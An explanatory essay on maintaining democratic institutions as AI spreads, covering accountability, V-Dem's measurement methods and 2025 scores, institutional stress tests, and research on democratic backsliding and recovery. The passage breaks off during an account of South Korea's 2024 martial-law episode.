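# Maintaining democratic institutions against erosion by AI

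## What self-government depends on and what maintaining it means

Self-government is people's capacity to form judgements about common problems and act on those judgements through institutions they can hold accountable. Citizens have to be able to form, dispute and revise their views without systematic distortion. Officials have to register those views, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats these as the social and political halves of one capacity. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers self-government when it damages either half or the connection between them.

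A democratic institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations through which people govern themselves. Examples include election authorities, courts, legislatures and a free press. The expectations are as much a part of the institution as the rules, because a court whose orders officials ignore no longer does a court's job, even if it still has its judges and its statute. Much of what institutions do is deliberation, which means reaching judgements on public matters by exchanging reasons that others can see and contest.

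Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democracy, usually by elected governments. V-Dem, a research project that scores countries every year, calls it autocratization. *Constitutional Crisis and Constitutional Rot* (Balkin 2017) cites the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the institutions that sustain a democracy. Her definition covers only weakening led by the state, but institutions can also weaken without anyone in government intending it, and much of the worry about AI concerns such cases.

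### Accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than "accountability" as people often use it, as a loose synonym for good government, and an observer can check whether a given relationship meets it.

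Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences for the actor, belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against government. In many countries they cannot punish anyone, yet they can be very effective at getting wrongs put right. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office that uncovers waste usually has to rely on parliament to pressure the minister.

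Transparency and consultation resemble accountability but fall outside this definition. Transparency gives a forum material to examine but does not oblige anyone to examine it. Consultation happens before there is a decision to account for. An agency could therefore publish all its files and invite comments from the whole country without being accountable to anyone.

*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) classifies accountability by who holds the government to account. In vertical accountability, citizens do so through elections and political parties. In horizontal accountability, other parts of the state do so, as when legislatures, courts and oversight bodies demand information from the executive and punish misconduct. In diagonal accountability, the press and civil society do so, civil society being the associations people form outside the state. Journalists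 can expose a minister's misconduct but cannot punish it, so their work has effect only if voters, judges or legislators act on it.

The three kinds of accountability can change at different times. In South Africa's transition from apartheid, Lührmann and colleagues find that horizontal accountability improved from 1984 and diagonal accountability from 1990, while vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. Across the 177 states and territories in their data, though, the three tend to rise and fall together. Horizontal and vertical accountability correlate at 0.72, and each correlates with diagonal accountability at above 0.8, which fits the idea that the press and civil society inform both voters and oversight bodies. All three indices rely on expert judgements, which may make the three look somewhat more closely related than they are.

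### Government as a loop

In the 1960s the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch described government as a system that takes in information, processes it and sends results back to the public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues build on that model and divide it into input, processing and feedback stages. An invented everyday example shows what happens in each stage.

An environmental agency proposes to lower the limit on nitrate in drinking water. It opens the proposal to public comment, which lets anyone submit views before the agency decides. A parents' group supports the proposal and a farmers' union opposes it. The manager of a small rural waterworks writes that the filter she would need costs twice the agency's estimate at her scale. Public comment is part of the input stage, along with voting, petitions, protests, lawsuits and everyday dealings with officials.

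The agency then processes the comments. Staff sort them, and an engineer checks the manager's figure against quotations from filter makers and confirms it. Lawyers check whether the statute allows a later deadline for small suppliers. The head of the agency signs a rule that gives small suppliers five years to comply, instead of the two in the draft.

At the feedback stage, the agency publishes the rule and its reasons, including its answer on the cost of filters. The farmers' union can sue, and a judge can ask whether the agency dealt with the union's objection. A legislative committee can summon the head of the agency. A local reporter can investigate which suppliers got the extra years and why, and voters can consider all of this at the next election. The waterworks manager has learned that a well-documented letter can move a deadline, and she will probably write again about the next proposal.

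Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues care most about the connections between the stages. Comments have to be capable of changing the rule, and the published reasons have to be clear enough for people to dispute. If the manager's letter never reached the engineer, the agency would still receive comments, issue a rule, and publish reasons on its website, so an outsider might notice nothing wrong.

This model of the loop is simplified. A lawsuit, for instance, is both a response to the last decision and an input to the next one. Organised and wealthy groups have also long had better access to the loop than anyone else. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that AI did not create this inequality, but they think it can make it worse.

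### Why institutions need upkeep

Institutions depend partly on unwritten norms. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that two of these, mutual toleration and forbearance, have helped preserve American democracy. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Completely uncharted territory’* defines mutual toleration as parties accepting each other as legitimate rivals, and forbearance as politicians holding back from using their legal powers to the full. In a lecture that Clark University reported, Ziblatt called such norms "soft guardrails" that reinforce a constitution.

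Balkin gives an example of what happens when politicians abandon unspoken rules of fair play. In President Obama's last year in office, the Republican majority in the Senate refused to hold a hearing for anyone he nominated to the Supreme Court. Democrats believed this broke such a rule, but the law did not clearly require a hearing. Balkin expected the episode to shape how Democrats would behave in turn. Courts cannot enforce such a norm, so it lasts only as long as people follow it and expect their opponents to do the same.

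Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, calls the longer process "constitutional rot" and separates it from constitutional crisis, a brief period when the constitution is about to fail at keeping disagreement within ordinary politics. Rot can last for decades, as those in power respond less to public opinion and more to a small circle of backers while elections carry on as before. He names four things that speed it up: loss of trust, polarization, economic inequality, and policy disasters such as the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. Each tends to worsen the others. Polarized politicians, for example, stop listening to critics, make worse mistakes, and lose more of the public's trust. *The Big Picture* (2025), an essay on the blog Balkinization, applies the diagnosis to roughly the last forty years of American history. The diagnosis is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and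 the four factors are broad enough to fit many periods.

Rot in Balkin's sense involves ambitious politicians, but institutions can also change their function with much less drama. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces Germany's vocational training system back to an 1897 law that an authoritarian government intended to strengthen independent craftsmen against the labour movement. By the late twentieth century, the same system had become a pillar of cooperation between employers and unions. Germany lost two wars and changed regime several times in between, yet the most important revisions came in quieter times, through small adjustments that added up. Thelen studies economic institutions, and this one arguably changed for the better. But if an institution can take on a new purpose by small steps, a democratic one can lose its old purpose in the same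 way, and the loss will be hard to notice because its name and most of its rules stay the same.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) adds a reason why standing still is not enough. It models politics as a contest between the elite who control the state and the rest of society. The elite build the state's capacity to tax and administer, which pays for public goods but can also be used to control people. Society builds its own capacity to organise and act together. Each side finds it easier to build more capacity once it has passed a certain threshold, so small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. If the elite pull far ahead, a despotic state develops, as in early modern Prussia. If society is much stronger, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro. Where the two are closely matched, as in Switzerland, each keeps investing because the other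 does, and both end up with more capacity than under either alternative. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the same economists, calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Acemoglu's work, describes it as state and society both having to adapt to preserve liberty.

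In this model, the same increase in state power can move a weak state into the balanced region and a balanced state out of it, towards despotism. A tool that makes officials more effective could therefore help or harm self-government, depending on how well citizens can already check those officials and whether their capacity to do so grows too. The model is a theory of how states develop over very long periods, illustrated with a few historical comparisons, and it does not formally cover democratization. It supports the general point about balance better than it supports a forecast for any particular country.

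Maintenance is the recurring work of inspecting, repairing, staffing, rehearsing and using an institution so that it keeps doing its job. For the nitrate rule, inspecting means checking periodically whether letters like the waterworks manager's still reach an engineer and still change rules. If they don't, somebody has to repair the procedure, perhaps by changing how staff sort the comments. Staffing means employing an engineer who can judge a cost estimate without asking the firm that sells the filters. Rehearsing means practising what staff would do in a possible failure, such as a hundred thousand comments arriving on the last afternoon. Using an institution is also maintenance, though it seldom looks like it. If a legislative committee never summons the head of an agency, its members forget how to question one, and the agency stops preparing answers.

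Maintaining democratic institutions can include changing them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chapter by Dirk Helbing and co-authors, which argues that democracies need to restore damaged safeguards, revive weakened habits such as public debate, and adopt new methods.

### What AI changes

A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce and interpret language. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step.

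AI has made it much easier to produce text, arguments and persuasion, and to take administrative actions such as filing a form or lodging an appeal. Verification has not become easier to the same degree, and human attention has not grown to match. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received calls in which an artificial copy of President Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. Deceptive calls existed before AI, but AI has made convincing ones easier to produce. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the means of tracing and correcting such deceptions may not keep pace.

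Their argument does not depend on fraud or malfunctioning AI systems. They imagine a comment procedure that verifies every sender's identity, so that each submission comes from a real person entitled to write. Officials have long taken a coherent, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its author knows and cares about the subject. Once most people write with AI assistance, officials can no longer infer much about effort or knowledge from the polish or number of letters. They can then misread the public even though every comment is genuine, and the volume of comments could also overwhelm them.

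AI can also reduce the work of reading and checking. Agency staff can have a language model sort comments and flag doubtful claims, and *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola 2026) counts AI-assisted fact-checking among the existing uses that help democracy. This narrows the gap, though how far is an empirical question. Some of the work is still hard to hand over to software. An AI agent could ask filter makers for quotations, but an official has to take responsibility for the figure that goes into the rule. Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum that can judge and impose consequences, and cheaper computing does not give judges and legislators more time to do this.

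By making writing easier, AI also helps people whom the old procedures shut out. Serge Sharoff observes, in a chapter summarised by Pournaras and colleagues, that public debate often favours those who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. AI can put official language into plain words and help people turn everyday experience into an argument that others will recognise. The waterworks manager might never have written without such help. Her letter would then be a gain for participation, but officials still could not infer from its polish how much work went into it. This case fits Giovanola's description of risks and opportunities as "opposite faces of the same capabilities".

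AI could also improve public services. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, argue that better services can help rebuild trust between citizens and government. They describe Engaged California, a programme in which state officials used AI tools to make sense of what residents told them. In a survey of Californians in the summer of 2025, only 4 percent said AI had significantly improved their access to government services, and 37 percent said they did not know.

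## Measuring whether institutions are weakening, and testing them before they fail

People who use an institution often cannot tell whether it is weakening, so researchers who study democratic decline mostly ask specialists. The largest project of this kind is V-Dem, whose main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, gives each country a yearly score from 0 to 1 that combines the quality of its elections with the legal and institutional limits on its executive.

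### How experts' answers become a score

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains how the V-Dem project collects its ratings. V-Dem divides its questions into surveys on subjects such as elections, the judiciary and the media, and tries to find at least five experts to answer each survey for each country. One question is how likely the legislature would be to investigate if the executive did something illegal. The indices are based mainly on what happens in practice rather than on what the law says. Most of the experts are academics, and V-Dem aims for at least three in five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate. It turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials, and keeps the experts' names secret, partly because rating one's own government can be dangerous.

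Two experts can agree on the facts and still give different ratings, because one calls "substantial" what the other calls "limited". In a plain average, a country with strict raters would look worse governed than it is. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country as well, and about 600 have done so. If an expert rates both countries harshly and the second country's other raters do not, the expert is probably strict. Experts also rate short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same description, so any difference in the ratings must come from the raters.

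According to Our World in Data's *The 'Varieties of Democracy' data*, a statistical model combines the experts' ratings of real and hypothetical countries with their stated confidence in those ratings, and produces a best estimate with an upper and a lower bound. V-Dem's checks for bias found only that experts tend to be stricter about their own country. The model is well suited to correcting steady differences between raters, but a change of mood that affects all the experts at once is much harder to correct because it leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

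V-Dem then combines the estimates into two numbers. The Electoral Democracy Index, P below, has five parts: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, the right to vote, and whether elected officials hold power. Half of P is a weighted average of the five parts and the other half is their product, so a very low score on one part greatly reduces the product half. P can fall even if voting and counting don't get worse, because it includes freedom of expression. The liberal component, L, is the simple average of three scores: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and civil liberties with equality before the law.

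The formula for the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) is:

LDI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The first two terms give a country some credit for either quality alone, and the third gives credit only to the extent that it has both. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with a middling P of 0.5 and a perfect L of 1 would score exactly 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at the formula "tentatively", and other researchers could reasonably weight the terms differently.

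Suppose a country's elections, press freedom and the other components of P don't change, so P stays at 0.80. Meanwhile, its legislature stops investigating ministers, its government starts ignoring some court orders, and civil liberties suffer a little.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral Democracy Index (P) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Legislative constraints | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.60 |
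| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Liberal component (L) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Raising 0.80 to the power 1.585 gives about 0.70. The score before is 0.175 + 0.225 + 0.315 = 0.715, and the score after is 0.175 + 0.150 + 0.210 = 0.535. The country has lost a quarter of its score with no change in how it votes. In a country with a P of only 0.5, the same collapse in L would lower the score by about 0.125 instead of 0.18, because the formula gives less weight to checks on the executive where elections are poor.

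### What the 2026 figures show

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's population living in autocracies. They classify 44 countries as backsliding, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 as democratizing, down from 27. Media censorship is the most common tactic in the backsliding countries and has worsened in 32 of them.

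These figures depend a good deal on whether one counts countries or people. The average country's score has fallen back to its 1995 level, about 10 percent below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level and about 30 percent below its peak, because several very large countries have become less democratic. India, which Nord and colleagues class as an autocracy, affects the 74 percent far more than dozens of small states do. V-Dem's steering committee notes in its statement on the same dataset that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both descriptions are accurate, but "the world is becoming less democratic" fits the population figures better than the typical country.

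The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell more in 2025 than any other country's, from 0.75 to 0.57, or 24 percent. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179. The steering committee counts only 36 larger one-year drops among the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, the largest of them in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. According to V-Dem's model, there is a 68 percent chance that the true American score for 2025 is between 0.51 and 0.62. The exact rank is therefore uncertain, but even 0.62 is well below the best estimate for 2024.

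The score for legislative constraints fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61. Judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84, and the combined score for civil liberties and equality before the law fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.82. Some of the underlying ratings fell much further. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for whether Congress investigates wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the rating for oversight by bodies outside the legislature fell from 3.2 to 1.4. As evidence that these checks on the executive weakened, Nord and colleagues cite President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, at 17 or more agencies. They also compare the 225 executive orders he signed in 2025 with the 49 laws Congress passed, nearly all on minor matters.

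The Electoral Democracy Index also fell, from 0.84 to 0.74, mainly because of declines in freedom of expression and the media. V-Dem rates American elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. Putting the published component scores into the formula, with the 2023 figure for civil liberties standing in for 2024, shows that the fall in L alone would have lowered the overall score to about 0.67. So roughly half of the American decline came from weaker limits on the executive and half from the electoral index.

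V-Dem's next chance to rate American elections will be the congressional elections of November 2026. Staffan Lindberg, the report's editor, said in V-Dem's announcement that the country's score would fall further if those ratings also declined.

### The dispute over expert ratings

Nearly all of these numbers involve expert judgement, which Little and Meng (2023) doubt is reliable for this purpose. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, they looked instead at indicators that need little or no judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If governments around the world were rigging elections in their own favour, we would expect incumbents to lose less often. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the preceding decade.

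Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and objective indicators. The experts may have become biased. Someone who keeps reading that democracy is in retreat everywhere may rate the country she knows lower, and her rating then feeds into more such articles. Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may instead have turned to subtler methods that do not show up in election results. In that case, the experts are right and the objective indicators are measuring the wrong things.

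Replying in the same debate, V-Dem researchers Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that any measure has to trade breadth against the risk of bias, and that whether democracy has declined depends heavily on how it is defined. A count of how often incumbents lose, for example, does not measure whether courts can stop a minister, and objective indicators also contain errors. The researchers checked whether experts had produced the decline by lowering their old ratings. They found that experts had left most ratings alone, and that their revisions raised scores on some questions and lowered them on others.

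This last check answers only part of the objection. It shows that revisions did not create the trend, but an expert could still have become more pessimistic with each new year. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, by Democratic Erosion (2025), a scholarly network, notes that subjective measures carry more risk of bias, while objective ones may miss forms of erosion that are hard to measure. It also describes records of individual events, such as an attack on a newspaper or a court's refusal to back down. Events are easier to verify than a general rating but hard to combine into a score that can be compared between countries.

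Worldwide pessimism among experts is a poor explanation for the 2025 fall in the United States' score. It should have lowered scores in many countries, but V-Dem found that the great majority were stable that year and that the American fall was about three times the next largest. A bias specific to the experts on America is more plausible. Most experts are academics, and Nord and colleagues list universities among the administration's targets, so some raters may have had personal reasons for alarm. This could have exaggerated the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the dismissals of inspectors general and the small number of laws passed are on public record and also suggest a decline.

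Little and Meng's kind of evidence could hardly have shown the change, because there was no national election in 2025 to add to the incumbents' electoral record. Someone who defines democracy as the ability of voters to remove a government would therefore have little reason yet to say that American democracy had declined by a quarter. If the definition includes a legislature and courts that restrain the government between elections, as the Liberal Democracy Index does, there is good reason to think the decline was large, although its exact size is uncertain.

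### What a yearly score misses

Nord and colleagues published the scores for December 31, 2025 in March 2026. An institution's failure in January 2026 will therefore not affect a published score until the 2027 edition. Some judgements take longer, because V-Dem's method can identify the end of a democratic recovery only in hindsight. The same report dates the end of Ecuador's recovery to 2022.

Small changes can also escape notice. When Nord and colleagues count the countries where an indicator has declined, they include only falls of at least half a point, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, and only if the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. This rule sensibly keeps noise out of the count, but it also hides slow drift of the kind Thelen traced in German vocational training, because a change of a tenth of a point would not be counted. A reader cannot recover such drift by comparing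 this year's report with an old one, either. V-Dem's *Download the data* warns against comparing scores from different versions of the dataset, since experts may revise past ratings and V-Dem recalculates the whole series every year. Anyone who wants a trend should take every year's scores from the latest version.

National scores also cover few of the procedures where AI is likely to cause trouble first. If the waterworks manager's letter about nitrate filters stopped reaching an engineer, neither P nor L would change. V-Dem asks how widely governments consult before important decisions, but that question belongs to its separate measure of deliberation and covers the country as a whole, so the score would not reveal one agency's overwhelmed inbox.

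When a score does fall, researchers cannot tell from it how much AI contributed. Coppedge and colleagues leave the causes of democracy out of their indices so that other researchers can study causes separately. The executive orders and dismissals in the American case required no AI. To isolate an effect of AI, a researcher would need a comparison, for example between agencies that received a surge of machine-written comments and similar agencies that did not. The comparison would require records from both groups from before the surge, which few agencies will have unless they start collecting them in advance.

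### Four measures an institution could take itself

The measures proposed below use information that an agency, court or election office already has or could collect cheaply, and an office could review the measures every month. Only experience could show whether they give early warning.

To measure the **share of submissions verified**, the agency draws a random sample of the comments it has received and asks the named senders whether they sent them. If 150 of 200 people confirm, the estimate is 75 percent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. People who do not answer need a separate category, because the name may be false or the person may only have been busy. A person who confirms a comment may have had AI write it, which is legitimate, and the share does not measure whether anyone in the agency read the comments.

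If an office starts with no backlog, receives 1,000 appeals a week and can decide 950, its backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. Dividing the backlog by the weekly output gives the approximate wait for a new appeal, here a little under three weeks. If AI tools instead make appeals so easy to write that 2,000 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 1,050 a week, and after ten weeks a new appeal would wait about eleven weeks. An office that records arrivals and decisions separately can see the problem in the first week, before waits grow long. It should also record the age of its oldest cases, because staff can keep the total down by deciding easy appeals and leaving the hard ones.

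**The share of appeals upheld** is the proportion of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes in the citizen's favour. A sudden rise may mean that the original decisions have become worse, perhaps after the office introduced new software, or that people have found better help in writing appeals. A fall could come from better decisions, an increase in weak appeals, or reviewers who have stopped looking closely. To narrow down the cause, the office can have an independent reviewer decide a random sample of cases again, including cases in which nobody appealed. Unappealed cases matter because, if people appeal only 200 of 10,000 decisions, the appeals don't show whether the other 9,800 were correct.

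**Time from false claim to correction.** An election office would record when a false claim about voting first appeared, when staff learned of it, and when a correction reached the places where people had seen it. These times show which step is slow. An office that takes nine hours to notice a fake recording and twenty minutes to answer it needs better monitoring, because a faster press team could save at most twenty minutes. Claims that nobody notices are never recorded, so the average can look good even if the office misses many of them. Outsiders could test for missed claims by planting harmless, clearly labelled errors in a practice version of the office's monitoring system.

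All four figures lose their value if they become targets. An official whose promotion depends on the backlog can shrink it by rejecting appeals unread, and one judged on the share of appeals upheld can pressure the reviewers. It would be safer for an audit office or a legislative committee to hold the raw records and check a sample periodically. The figures are also most useful when compared with the same office's earlier figures, since normal levels will differ greatly between, say, a welfare agency and a court. This is a reason to start collecting them before there is any sign of trouble.

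### Exercises, stress tests and simulations

People have to rehearse worse conditions to learn how an institution would cope with them, because monitoring only shows how it copes with its current load.

The most common form of rehearsal is the tabletop exercise, in which election staff, police, press officers and technicians sit in one room while an organiser describes a crisis step by step. For example, at seven in the morning a recording circulates in which the county clerk appears to say that polling places will open late, and by eight the telephone lines are full. Participants explain what they would do at each step, which can reveal that two offices each expect the other to issue the denial, or that the emergency number for a broadcaster is out of date. The US Department of Homeland Security began a national tabletop exercise for election offices, called Tabletop the Vote, in 2018.

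The European Commission has used a similar method with technology companies. In April 2024, before the European Parliament elections, it had large online platforms, national regulators and others work through invented cases of manipulation. Germany's regulator held its own stress test with platforms in January 2025, a few weeks before the federal election. The term "stress test" comes from banking, where supervisors calculate whether a bank's capital would survive a given loss and often publish the result for each bank. The election versions were closer to tabletop exercises. They let regulators and companies compare procedures and learn whom to call, but they produced no public score for each platform that outsiders could later compare with its conduct.

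People may act differently under pressure than they say they would in a meeting. A platform's representative can describe an escalation procedure accurately without knowing whether the night shift follows it. Exercises that make staff perform the task are more demanding and more informative. Staff have to find the fake recording among thousands of posts, reach the clerk, write the correction and get it published while someone times them.

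A more ambitious proposal is to simulate how an institution handles a large volume of AI-generated material. The environmental agency could copy its comment system, fill the copy with 100,000 machine-written comments, and hide among them 50 letters that each contain a checkable fact, such as the real price of a filter. Staff would sort the comments with their usual tools. If 45 of the 50 letters reached an engineer in a test with 1,000 comments, but only 20 did with 100,000, the agency would know roughly where its procedure breaks down. It could then change how it sorts comments and repeat the test. The copy has to be separate from the real docket, and the staff who normally sort comments should do the sorting, because a simulation that replaced them with software would mostly measure how well the software sorts.

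Such a test can measure an agency's capacity fairly well. But its designers can include only the attacks they have thought of, while a real campaign would adapt to whatever the agency does. A good result might also give officials too much confidence.

No published study appears to show that any of these methods predicts how an institution performs in a real emergency. A quiet election after an exercise is weak evidence that the exercise helped, since most elections are quiet anyway and offices that rehearse probably already have more staff and better managers. In a proper test, many offices would record how long a correction took during the exercise, how many planted letters the staff found, and which tasks nobody had been assigned. Researchers could then compare those results with what happened when similar trouble arrived, allowing for differences in size and budget. The test would be stronger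 if a state chose by lot which counties rehearsed first. Unlike a vote count, which can be audited against paper ballots, a rehearsal's results can't be checked until something goes wrong.

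## What has stopped or reversed democratic decline

No country can give every institution all the maintenance it could use. One way to decide where to begin is to compare democracies that avoided or recovered from backsliding with those that did not.

### Avoiding backsliding and surviving it

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) splits democratic resilience into two stages. A democracy shows "onset resilience" while backsliding has not begun, as in Switzerland and Canada. If it does begin, the democracy can still show "breakdown resilience" by halting the decline before becoming an autocracy, as South Korea did between 2008 and 2016.

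Boese and colleagues searched V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index from 1900 to 2019 for episodes of decline. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score has stopped falling for about five years or has clearly recovered. The study treats democracy as having broken down if the country abolishes meaningful multiparty elections, or if it keeps them but stays an autocracy through at least one election or for five years.

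By this measure, democracies seldom start to backslide. Boese and colleagues count 4,374 yearly observations of democracies that were not already in decline, and an episode began in only 96 of them, or about 2 percent. But since 1993 the risk has been about 2.7 percent a year, which over thirty years would leave only 44 percent of democracies without an episode. Nord and Lindberg (2025), in a policy brief for V-Dem, find that 54 percent have had no backsliding since 1994. This is higher than 44 percent partly because some countries backslid more than once.

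Democracies avoid episodes of decline much more often than they survive them. Of the 84 episodes that had finished by the end of 2019, only 19 (23 percent) ended without a breakdown of democracy.

Boese and colleagues then looked for conditions associated with resilience at each stage. Only countries already in decline can break down, and they differ from other democracies in many ways. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each democracy was to be in an episode of decline, and used that to correct their estimate of how likely it was to survive one. They measured most conditions a year before the outcome.

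| Condition | Avoiding backsliding | Surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that constrain the executive | More likely | More likely |
| Long past experience of democracy | More likely | More likely |
| Legislature that constrains the executive | No clear link | No clear link |
| Higher income per person | More likely, weak evidence | No clear link |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear link | More likely, weak evidence |
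| Military coup | Less likely | Less likely |

The result for courts has led some scholars to call the judiciary the "last bulwark" of democracy. But V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints includes whether the executive obeys court rulings, and a leader who means to dismantle democracy may start ignoring judges before the overall democracy score falls. Weak courts would then be an early symptom of backsliding as well as a possible cause. Measuring the courts a year earlier reduces this problem but does not remove it, and Boese and colleagues say they make no firm causal claims.

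### How many countries recover, and for how long

Boese and colleagues stop following a country when its democracy breaks down, but *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) also covers what happens afterwards. It identifies 98 cases between 1900 and 2022 of what V-Dem now calls U-turns, in which a substantial decline is followed within about five years by a substantial recovery that is at least partly a reaction to it. Almost half of all declines in that period became U-turns, as did 70 percent of those in its last thirty years. In 93 percent of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its old level of democracy.

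Most of these countries did not escape breakdown. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy first.

Nord and Lindberg conclude that would-be autocrats now find it much harder to make their rule last. Of 49 backsliding episodes in democracies since 1994 with a known outcome, 40 ended in breakdown, but democracy returned in 54 percent of those 40. Counting the nine without a breakdown, the country stayed democratic or became democratic again in roughly three in five of the 49 episodes.

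In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined whether recoveries lasted in countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They counted a recovery as lasting if the Electoral Democracy Index did not fall by more than 0.05 in the following five years. Before 1994, about four in five recoveries lasted. Of the 21 since 1994, five were too recent to judge, and 14 of the other 16 (88 percent) failed. Only Mali and Malawi passed, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year. The 88 percent is calculated from the counts in the accepted manuscript, which do not quite match its stated percentages.

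They offer three reasons. Loyalists whom the old government appointed stay in courts and agencies and block reform. Opposition coalitions include politicians who mainly want power and are slow to give up the extra powers they inherit. Outside support has weakened, as Western governments have cut aid for democracy while Russia and China offer money and political models of their own.

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, are also pessimistic. They count 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 and only four that have reversed the decline.

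| Researchers | Cases they count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Finished declines in democracies, 1900–2019 | 23% avoided breakdown |
| Nord and colleagues (2024) | Declines in any kind of regime, last 30 years to 2022 | 70% became U-turns |
| Nord and Lindberg | Democracies that broke down, 1994–2023 | 54% became democratic again |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Democracies that broke down and returned since 1994 | 2 of 21 held their level for five years |
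| Somer and McCoy | Countries that backslid since 1990 | 4 of 25 reversed the decline |

Four of these five results use V-Dem's scores, so the disagreement comes mostly from what the researchers count. The 70 percent figure includes autocracies that became harsher and then less harsh. Bianchi and colleagues note that of 68 U-turns that restored a country's earlier level of democracy, 36 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. The label can also be loose. V-Dem recorded a U-turn in Tunisia because elections resumed after President Saïed seized extra powers in 2021, although most parties boycotted those elections and they were meant to legitimize his rule.

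The time window matters as much, because a recovery that fails a five-year test can still be part of a longer improvement. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of a failed recovery. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, then dismissed his own prime minister in 2018, and the family he had defeated returned to office in 2019. Mass protests drove that family out in 2022, and the country has since reached the highest score in its history, according to Nord and colleagues in the *Democracy Report 2026*.

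Researchers also disagree about what resilience should mean. Bianchi and colleagues and *Democratic resilience in Europe and its limits* both discuss the political scientist Wolfgang Merkel's definition, under which a resilient democracy must come out of a crisis better prepared for the next one. By that standard, a country that only returns to its earlier level of democracy is not resilient, since that level did not prevent the decline.

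However, Bianchi and colleagues' pessimistic figure covers fewer cases than the article's title suggests. It counts only democracies that broke down and came back. It leaves out those where the decline stopped before breakdown, such as Brazil and Poland, even though the article discusses both at length.

V-Dem's 2026 report lists ten U-turns still under way. Mauritius has gained the most, rising 0.29 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2023, followed by Poland, Thailand, Guatemala, Brazil, Bolivia, Lesotho, Botswana, Zambia and Benin. Five of the ten (Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) turned around before democracy broke down.

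Zambia is only technically on the list, because Nord and colleagues report that it is sliding back into autocracy. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous president had imprisoned on invented treason charges, won the 2021 election with the help of civic groups that monitored the vote. His government began by decriminalizing criticism of the president, but has since obstructed opposition parties and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it.

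### South Korea and Brazil

Late on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and a military decree banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly building. The 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed a fence to get in, as did other members, while aides piled furniture against the doors and citizens blocked military vehicles in the street. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to demand it. He agreed to lift it a few hours later.

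The vote could take place because soldiers already inside the building did not clear the chamber. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the members dragged out and that he had not carried out the order.

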